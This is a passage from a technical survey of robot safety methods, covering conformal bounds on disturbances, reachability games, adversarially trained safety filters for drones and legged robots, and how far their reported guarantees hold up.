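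This result assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Human motion violates this assumption because errors from neighbouring moments resemble each other, and a new worker may move differently from the ones in the data. The robot can also change how the worker moves. If the designer collects the errors while the robot keeps its distance, and the resulting small set then lets the robot come closer, the worker may start to react to the robot, and the old errors would no longer apply.

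The guarantee allows the person to leave the conformal set in up to 10% of cases, but it does not limit how far outside the set she may be. A designer who needs such a limit still has to make a worst-case assumption.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to protect a small drone from unknown forces such as wind. A neural network estimates the disturbance and retrains about twice a second during the flight. Ten times a second, the method computes a bound on the network's recent errors, giving more weight to the latest ones. A safety filter runs 100 times a second and looks for a control that is safe for every disturbance within this bound of the estimate. The paper's general formula lets the robot choose its control after the disturbance is known, which a real robot cannot do. In the tested drone model, the order has no effect because the disturbance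 and the control contribute separate terms.

Weighting recent errors more heavily reduces the problem of changing conditions but does not remove it. The bound can still contain the true disturbance less often than intended, by an amount that depends on how much the errors have changed. In simulation, the target was 60% because a higher target made the drone too cautious at the start. The bound that adapted during flight contained the true disturbance 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the scenario, and took about 10 seconds to approach the target.

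No simulated flight with the new method broke the distance limit, although the bound was wrong about 40% of the time. Many of these errors were probably harmless, since a gust that pushes the drone away from an obstacle poses no danger. The coverage rate is therefore not the probability of staying safe. As with the quadcopter's rollouts, the rate for a single moment also doesn't give the rate for a whole flight.

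### Bounding a disturbance that no sensor measures

The drone cannot measure the true disturbance, so it cannot compute the network's errors directly. One option is to estimate the disturbance from the change between consecutive states, but then the bound is only as good as the estimate. The other is to measure the error in the predicted state and convert it into a bound on the disturbance. Pan and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated disturbance is at most

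(L_t·l_t + L_h·l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)·q

with the stated probability. Here q is the conformal bound on the error of the predicted state. L_t and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the true and estimated disturbance as the state changes, and l_t and l_h are those of the true and predicted path over time. The designer has to assume a value for L_t, because it describes the unknown disturbance.

The paper applies this formula with mismatched time intervals. The proof compares prediction errors at two times one unit apart, which is one second if the other quantities are in seconds. But the errors that determine q come from predictions one step ahead, which is 0.01 seconds in the simulations. If the network completely misses a constant disturbance of 1 m/s², the disturbance changes the speed by only 0.01 m/s in one step. If the network's estimate is also constant, the Lipschitz terms are zero, so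 the formula gives a bound of 0.02 m/s² when the true error is 1 m/s². For the bound to be valid, q would have to cover predictions over a full second, or all the quantities would have to use the time step as their unit.

In the simulations, the Lipschitz terms were large enough to hide this problem, and the bound was wider than intended. In one scenario, with one obstacle and a disturbance that changed over time, the bound was so wide that learning became pointless. The drone using this bound stayed 2.62 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.59 m under a robust filter that did not learn the disturbance and 0.36 m under the version that estimated the disturbance from consecutive states.

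For the real flights, Pan and colleagues used the estimate from consecutive states and raised the target to 90%. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight past two obstacles while three fans blew air at 7.6 m/s. It was supposed to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle.

| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
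| Learning in flight, early start | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learning in flight, later start | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Trained beforehand | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Trained beforehand and fine-tuned | 1.38% | 0.12 m |
| Older adaptive method | 53% | 0.06 m |

The figures are averages over five flights. If each flight lasted 150 seconds, like those the paper shows, the drone was too close for about 0.6 seconds per flight with the later start and 2 seconds with the early one. With the early start, its smallest distance was about 0.88 m. The new method was much safer than the older adaptive one and let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did. But it broke the limit at least six times as often as the robust filter, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of safety at all times.

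A worker would be a harder test than the fans, because the wind did not react to the drone and the gusts were similar on every lap. The conformal bound used errors from roughly the last second of flight. If a worker has kept her hands still for the last second, those errors are small, and the bound is tightest just as she begins to reach.

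## Training against a learned adversary

A person near a robot can keep reacting to it. The gradient searches in earlier sections look for a single bad state or the worst disturbance at a given state. To test a robot against a sequence of moves, researchers train a second policy to act as the disturbance. At each time step, this adversary observes the state and chooses, for example, a push on the robot's body or an acceleration of the person's hand. The inner loop improves the adversary, and the outer loop improves the robot's policy against it.

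A valid robust certificate covers every such sequence, but the designer first needs a candidate for φ and usually equations for computing φ̇. Training against an adversary requires only a simulator, and it also produces an approximate certificate.

### The safety game and its value

The robot and the disturbance play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The state moves in discrete steps from x to f(x, u, w), where u is the robot's control and w the disturbance. The robot wants to keep the specification ρ as low as possible at all times, and the disturbance wants to drive it up. The value of the game at x is the highest ρ that will occur if both play as well as they can:

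φ(x) = min over robot policies of max over disturbance policies of the highest ρ from x onward

For the braking robot, ρ is 0.5 − d, and it peaks when the robot stops closing in. If the worker stands still, the peak is 0.5 + v²/8 − d. If she can accelerate at 1 m/s² and the robot can back away, the peak is 0.5 + v²/6 − d. These are the tight indices from the earlier sections. The value function is therefore a certificate, and the set where φ ≤ 0 is the largest possible safe set. From any state outside it, some disturbance breaks the limit whatever policy the robot follows.

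The value satisfies the discrete-time Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games in the 1950s:

φ(x) = max{ ρ(x), min over u of max over w of φ(f(x, u, w)) }

The danger at x is either the danger now or the danger that the robot can't avoid from the next step on, whichever is greater. The robot commits to u before the disturbance chooses w, as in the robust condition of the previous section. (Most papers on this game write it with the opposite sign.)

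Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis solves the equation on a grid of states. It starts with φ = ρ at every grid point, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side until the values stop changing. With 100 grid points per state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 values. Five variables need 10 billion, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a sixth raises this to 4 terabytes. The computer must also compare many combinations of controls and disturbances at each point. These demands limit the method to about five state variables in practice, while a four-legged robot has 36.

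### ISAACS: three networks in place of a grid

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, approximate the value with reinforcement learning. They train a controller network that chooses u, a disturbance network that chooses w, and a safety critic. The critic estimates Q(x, u, w), the highest ρ that will follow if the two sides make these moves at x and then follow their policies. (In Liu, Liu and Dolan's method, the critic was the search for counterexamples. Here it only estimates the danger.)

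In each training cycle, according to Hsu and colleagues' poster, the two policies play simulated games, and the algorithm uses the recorded moves to update the critic and both policies. It then plays policies against one another and ranks them on a leaderboard. Without the leaderboard, a controller could get better at beating the latest adversary while losing to an older one.

The critic learns to match a discounted form of the Isaacs equation. Later papers from the same group write the target for Q(x, u, w) as

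(1 − γ)·ρ(x′) + γ·max{ ρ(x′), Q(x′, u′, w′) }

where x′ is the next state, u′ and w′ are the moves that the policies make there, and γ is slightly below 1. Without the discount, a critic that assigned the same very high danger to every state would also satisfy the equation. The discount removes this false solution but gives distant danger less weight. Suppose ρ stays at −0.5 for 50 steps and then unavoidably reaches 0.1. With γ = 0.99 the discounted value is −0.14, so the critic counts the state as safe. With γ = 0.999 it is 0.07, which correctly counts as unsafe.

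Hsu and colleagues do not rely on the learned controller to keep the robot safe. Their filter checks each action that the task controller proposes:

1. It simulates the path that results if the robot takes the action once and then follows the learned safety controller.
2. It computes a tube around this path that contains every state the allowed disturbances could produce.
3. It widens the tube by the size of the robot's body. If the tube touches no obstacle, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the robot follows the last path that passed the check.

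The guarantee comes from the tube, so it depends on the model and the disturbance limits but not on how well either policy was trained. A poor safety controller fails the check more often and makes the robot more cautious.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, for which they could still compute the exact worst-case disturbance on a grid. The filter had no violations against that disturbance, though it was moderately more cautious than the grid solution. The learned controller without the tube check mostly did well but had some violations.

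### MAGICS and the order of updates

In ISAACS, each network follows its own gradient as if the others were fixed, which can make training go round in circles. Suppose the controller has one parameter θ, the disturbance has one parameter ψ, and the danger is

−½θ² + 2θψ − ½ψ²

The disturbance's best reply to any θ is ψ = 2θ, which makes the danger 1.5θ², so the controller should choose θ = 0. But while ψ is still close to zero, the term −½θ² lets the controller reduce the danger by moving θ away from zero. If both parameters learn at the same rate, they circle around zero and drift slightly outward with each round. If the disturbance learns four times as fast, it stays close to its best reply and both parameters settle at zero.

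*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds this remedy into a three-player game in which the critic leads, the controller follows and the disturbance moves last. In each round, the critic updates first and most slowly. The controller and the disturbance then update together, with a higher learning rate for the disturbance. FAC-SIS also trains its policy faster than its certificate, but has no adversary. In MAGICS, the critic's gradient includes an extra term for how both policies would respond to a change in the critic. In one version of the algorithm, computing this term exactly makes an update take 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary update, so MAGICS uses an approximation that takes 1.8 times as much.

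They prove that training converges with probability one to a local minimax equilibrium if it starts close enough to such an equilibrium. The proof assumes smooth functions, unbiased noise, learning rates that shrink at suitable speeds, and a disturbance that learns sufficiently faster than the controller. They also prove that non-equilibrium points where all the gradients vanish are unstable if the disturbance learns fast enough, so training should not settle there.

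The theorem does not show that a newly initialised network starts close enough, or give a usable figure for how close it must be. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the adversary's parameters makes things worse for the robot, but a completely different way of pushing it might. The critic can also converge and still be wrong about states that are rare in the training data. The theorem therefore supports stable training but does not guarantee safety.

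Wang and colleagues held a tournament in which controllers had to swing up a pendulum and keep it within 10 degrees of vertical while an adversary applied a torque. They compared MAGICS with a version that kept only the faster-learning disturbance and one in which everything learned at the same rate. The entries below are the controllers' win rates with soft actor-critic (SAC) as the underlying algorithm.

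| Controller | Against the MAGICS adversary | Against the adversary with only faster learning | Against the equal-rate adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Faster disturbance only | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Equal rates | 61.3% | 60.3% | 80.3% |

The equal-rate controller won 80% of games against the adversary it trained with but only about 60% against the other two. A controller's record against its own adversary can therefore overstate its robustness by about 20 points. The adversary improved mostly through faster learning, since the critic's extra term made little consistent difference to the adversary's strength. When Wang and colleagues used a different underlying algorithm, the MAGICS controller had the best record against all three adversaries. But it still did best against its own adversary, winning 78.8% of games, compared with 67.4% against the hardest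 of the three.

Wang and colleagues trained a MAGICS policy and an ISAACS policy in simulation with forces of up to 50 newtons, then tested each on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot while a person tugged at it from different directions. With the MAGICS policy, the robot stayed up for all 25 seconds under a peak force above 120 newtons. With the ISAACS policy, it fell under a lower peak force. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they report only one trial for each policy and a person cannot tug exactly the same way twice.

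### A certificate that takes the action as an input

A filter that uses φ(x) has to predict the next state for every control it considers, which requires a model of the dynamics. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, avoid this by filtering with Q instead. In their method, called the robust Q-CBF (CBF stands for control barrier function), the exact Q is

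Q(x, u, w) = max{ ρ(x), φ(f(x, u, w)) }

The effect of the dynamics is already contained in Q, so the filter can evaluate an action without equations of motion. Training still needs a simulator or a physical system that returns the next state. The filter looks for the control closest to the task controller's proposal that satisfies

max over w of Q(x, u, w) ≤ c·φ(x)

with c between 0 and 1. (The general version allows other increasing functions in place of multiplication by c.) If φ is −0.5 and c is 0.9, for example, the next state's φ must be at most −0.45. The robot can approach the boundary only gradually.

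At every state in the safe set, some control satisfies this condition. The best control brings the left side down to φ(x), which is at most c·φ(x) because φ(x) is zero or negative. Oh and colleagues use this argument to prove that the exact value function is a robust barrier function on the largest safe set.

The filter still has to find the worst disturbance w for each control u it considers. Searching for w would be too slow, so a neural network chooses it based on the state x and the control u. The adversary from the original training game is unsuitable because it has only learned to respond to one controller, and the filter might choose a control to which the adversary responds badly. Oh and colleagues therefore train a separate disturbance network against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs.

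They first tested the method on a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of vertical, with limited torque and a limited disturbing force. The learned safe set nearly matched the largest possible one, computed on a grid, and was much larger than that of a valid hand-designed certificate. They then ran 20 trajectories from near the boundary of each safe set, against a worst-case disturbance computed for each filter, and none failed. But a third filter, whose hand-designed certificate was not valid for the pendulum's torque limit, also passed all 20, so passing the test did not show that a certificate was valid.

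The larger test used a simulated Unitree Go2 with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. An adversary could apply up to 50 newtons to any point on its torso, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 100% of the time with the Q-CBF, 38% with a filter that switches to the safety controller at the last moment, and 16% with no filter. The switching filter also alternated abruptly between the two controllers, which often kept the robot from moving forward. The Q-CBF acts earlier, which leaves more margin for errors in the critic and may explain much of the difference.

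The 100% figure is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The test was also favourable, because the disturbance network that attacked the robot was the same one the Q-CBF used to predict attacks, so the filter's predictions matched the actual attacks.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The controller and the adversary train on imagined transitions and update at separate intervals. An imagined run stops when it reaches a state too unlike the training data, because the data don't support the model's predictions there. The resulting filter is therefore limited by both the data and the adversary.

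### The human as an opponent

A safety guarantee based on worst-case human motion needs only physical limits on how a person can move, not a model of her habits or intentions. It also covers the rare moments when she stumbles or is distracted. A robot is most likely to hurt her in those moments, and a predictor trained on recordings has few examples of them.

One objection to training against an adversary is that people rarely try to get hit. A car that prepares for every pedestrian to throw herself in front of it may never get past one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deception Game* that part of this over-caution instead comes from standard methods treating the robot's knowledge of the person as fixed for the whole encounter, even though the robot will keep learning about her as she moves.

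In the main example, a self-driving car does not know whether someone crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, while a Segway rider can cross at up to 8 m/s but only in one direction. A worst-case controller has to allow for both possibilities until the encounter is over.

Hu and colleagues add the robot's belief b, meaning the probability it gives to each type of person, to the state of the game. Leaving out sensor noise and the requirement that the car reach its destination, the Isaacs equation becomes

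φ(x, b) = max{ ρ(x), min over u of max over w in W(x, b) of φ(x′, b′) }

The disturbance set W(x, b) contains the actions of every type to which the robot assigns a probability of at least ε. Each action changes both the physical state and the belief, so the robot takes into account that a type it now considers unlikely may become likely again.

This gives the adversary a reason to move ambiguously, so that the robot cannot rule out the more dangerous type, and gives the robot a reason to make the person reveal her type. In one simulation, the person alternated between movements typical of each type. The car steered left, she responded with a movement that showed she was a pedestrian, and the car passed safely on the other side.

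In a simplified version with five state variables, Hu and colleagues solved the game on a grid and ran 1,000 trials with ε = 0.2. A controller that relied on the most likely type failed in 11% of them and took 4.5 seconds on average. The worst-case controller never failed but took 6.3 seconds. The Deception Game controller also never failed, and it took 4.7 seconds.

The full version has 18 state variables, including beliefs about where the person is going, so Hu and colleagues used ISAACS-style training instead of a grid. Each entry below gives the share of trials that ended in a failure, then the share that the car did not complete within 10 seconds, including failures.

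| Simulated person | Most likely type | Worst case | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that respects the ε limit | 40.7%, 40.7% | 22.3%, 84.6% | 5.7%, 5.9% |
| The same adversary without the limit | 62.5%, 62.5% | 8.1%, 84.4% | 36.4%, 36.4% |
| Adversary that ignores the robot's beliefs | 5.2%, 5.2% | 7.4%, 81.2% | 1.0%, 1.5% |
| Person walking to a goal, with some randomness | 10.3%, 10.3% | 5.2%, 54.5% | 0.5%, 0.7% |

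With the person who simply walks to a goal, the worst-case controller left more than half the trials unfinished, which supports the objection to worst-case models. It also failed in some trials, which is more surprising because a controller designed for the worst case should be the safest. The worst-case controller on the grid had no failures, so these failures probably come from errors in learning.

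The Deception Game controller relies on the assumption that people do nothing the robot considers too unlikely. When the adversary violated this assumption, the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4%. The method would handle the worker at the bench gradually changing from assembling to reaching, because the robot could track the change in its belief and would have planned for it. It would not cover a worker who jerks her hand forward at a noise while the robot still gives "reaching" a probability close to zero. Setting the threshold ε to zero covers that case too, but makes the controller the same as the worst-case one.

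### Playing to win behind a safety filter

Sometimes the other agent is an actual opponent. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The method, S2C, first trains a robust filter using MAGICS and the Q-CBF. It then trains the robot to win with the filter in place, so the robot learns tactics that rarely make the filter intervene.

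Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, does not make a player exploitable. If both players use perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its policy, neither could do better with any other safe policy in the unfiltered game. The theorem does not cover an opponent willing to take unsafe actions, and learned filters are not perfect.

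In a simulated tournament with two equal players, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90%. The best of the eight other methods won 56%. Four of the eight were ordinary safe-learning methods, and the other four were the same policies with the S2C filter added after training. Adding the filter raised their safety by up to 22 points but their win rates by at most 7. In a second game with one attacker and one defender, it reduced the strongest baseline's win rate from 68% to 46%. A filter therefore reduces performance much less when the robot has trained with it, which is useful for cooperative robots too.

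In trials against a human opponent, the S2C robot scored in 7 of 10 attempts as attacker and defended successfully in 7 of 10. It avoided violations in 8 of the attacking trials and 9 of the defending trials. The next best method scored in 5 and defended in 6, a difference of only one or two trials. The human moved fast, with an average peak speed above 2 m/s in both roles. The robot's violation rate as attacker, 1 trial in 5, might be acceptable in a sport, but not where a robot works next to people. Under the game's rules, the player closing in faster is also at fault for a collision, whereas an industrial robot has to avoid hitting a worker even if the worker causes the collision.

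### Adversarial training without a certificate

A robot can also train against an adversary without learning a safety value. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their adversary alters the robot's sensor readings, commands and joint torques to make it fall, and the robot learns to keep walking or dancing regardless. The adversary's network and the robot's take turns training.

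An adversary that attacked at every step made the robot overcautious and worsened the robot's performance when it was not under attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the adversary for each attack. It learns to hold off on flat ground and attack when the robot is vulnerable, such as when it starts to climb stairs. They also address a "weak adversary dilemma", in which the attacker in a zero-sum game may stop improving, so the robot learns to resist only weak attacks. To counter this, they reward the adversary for tilting the robot or making it fall, as well as for the robot's losses.

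In simulation, a policy trained with random disturbances survived 94.4% of runs with random disturbances but none with the learned attacks. The adversarially trained policy survived 97.4% of runs with random disturbances and 95.7% with the learned attacks. On real slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, with 20 attempts on each, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the policy trained with random disturbances.

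These gains are large, but the training does not produce a safe set, as a learned safety value would. The robot therefore cannot check at run time whether it can still recover from its present state, and a safety filter has nothing to enforce. The adversary is also deliberately weaker than the worst case, because it is penalized for attacking. This is reasonable for a robot that should walk well in ordinary conditions and may occasionally fall, but it is less suitable for setting a minimum distance from a person.

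### When the adversary is too weak

A learned adversary, like any search, can miss the worst case, so it gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a controller is. A certificate fitted to games against the adversary therefore tends to label as safe some states from which no controller can keep the robot safe.

The effect is the same as setting the disturbance limit too low. If the worker can accelerate at 1 m/s², but the adversary playing her has learned to accelerate at only 0.7 m/s², a robot approaching at 2 m/s brakes too late and can come within 0.44 m of her, inside the 0.5 m limit. More games against the same adversary would not reveal the error.

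Oh and colleagues prove a partial result for this situation. If their disturbance network is locally optimal, an action that passes the filter's test against it also passes against every disturbance network with similar parameters. But networks with similar parameters usually produce similar attacks, so the result may not cover an attack that training missed. The result also assumes that the critic estimates the danger of each attack correctly. They recommend checking the learned filter after training, either with statistical calibration such as conformal prediction or by simulating an action's consequences at run time.

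These checks differ in how much they depend on the adversary. Calibration gives a probability for disturbances like those in the test runs, so the probability is too optimistic if the adversary in those runs was weak. Simulation against the learned adversary has the same weakness. The tube in ISAACS does not, because it contains the results of all allowed disturbances, including those the adversary never found. But the tube requires a model and a correct limit on the disturbance.

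Hsu and colleagues could confirm their filter's safety against the true worst case for a race car because the car has only five state variables, few enough to compute that worst case on a grid. No such reference exists for the four-legged robots, so they were tested against other networks or a person pulling on a rope.
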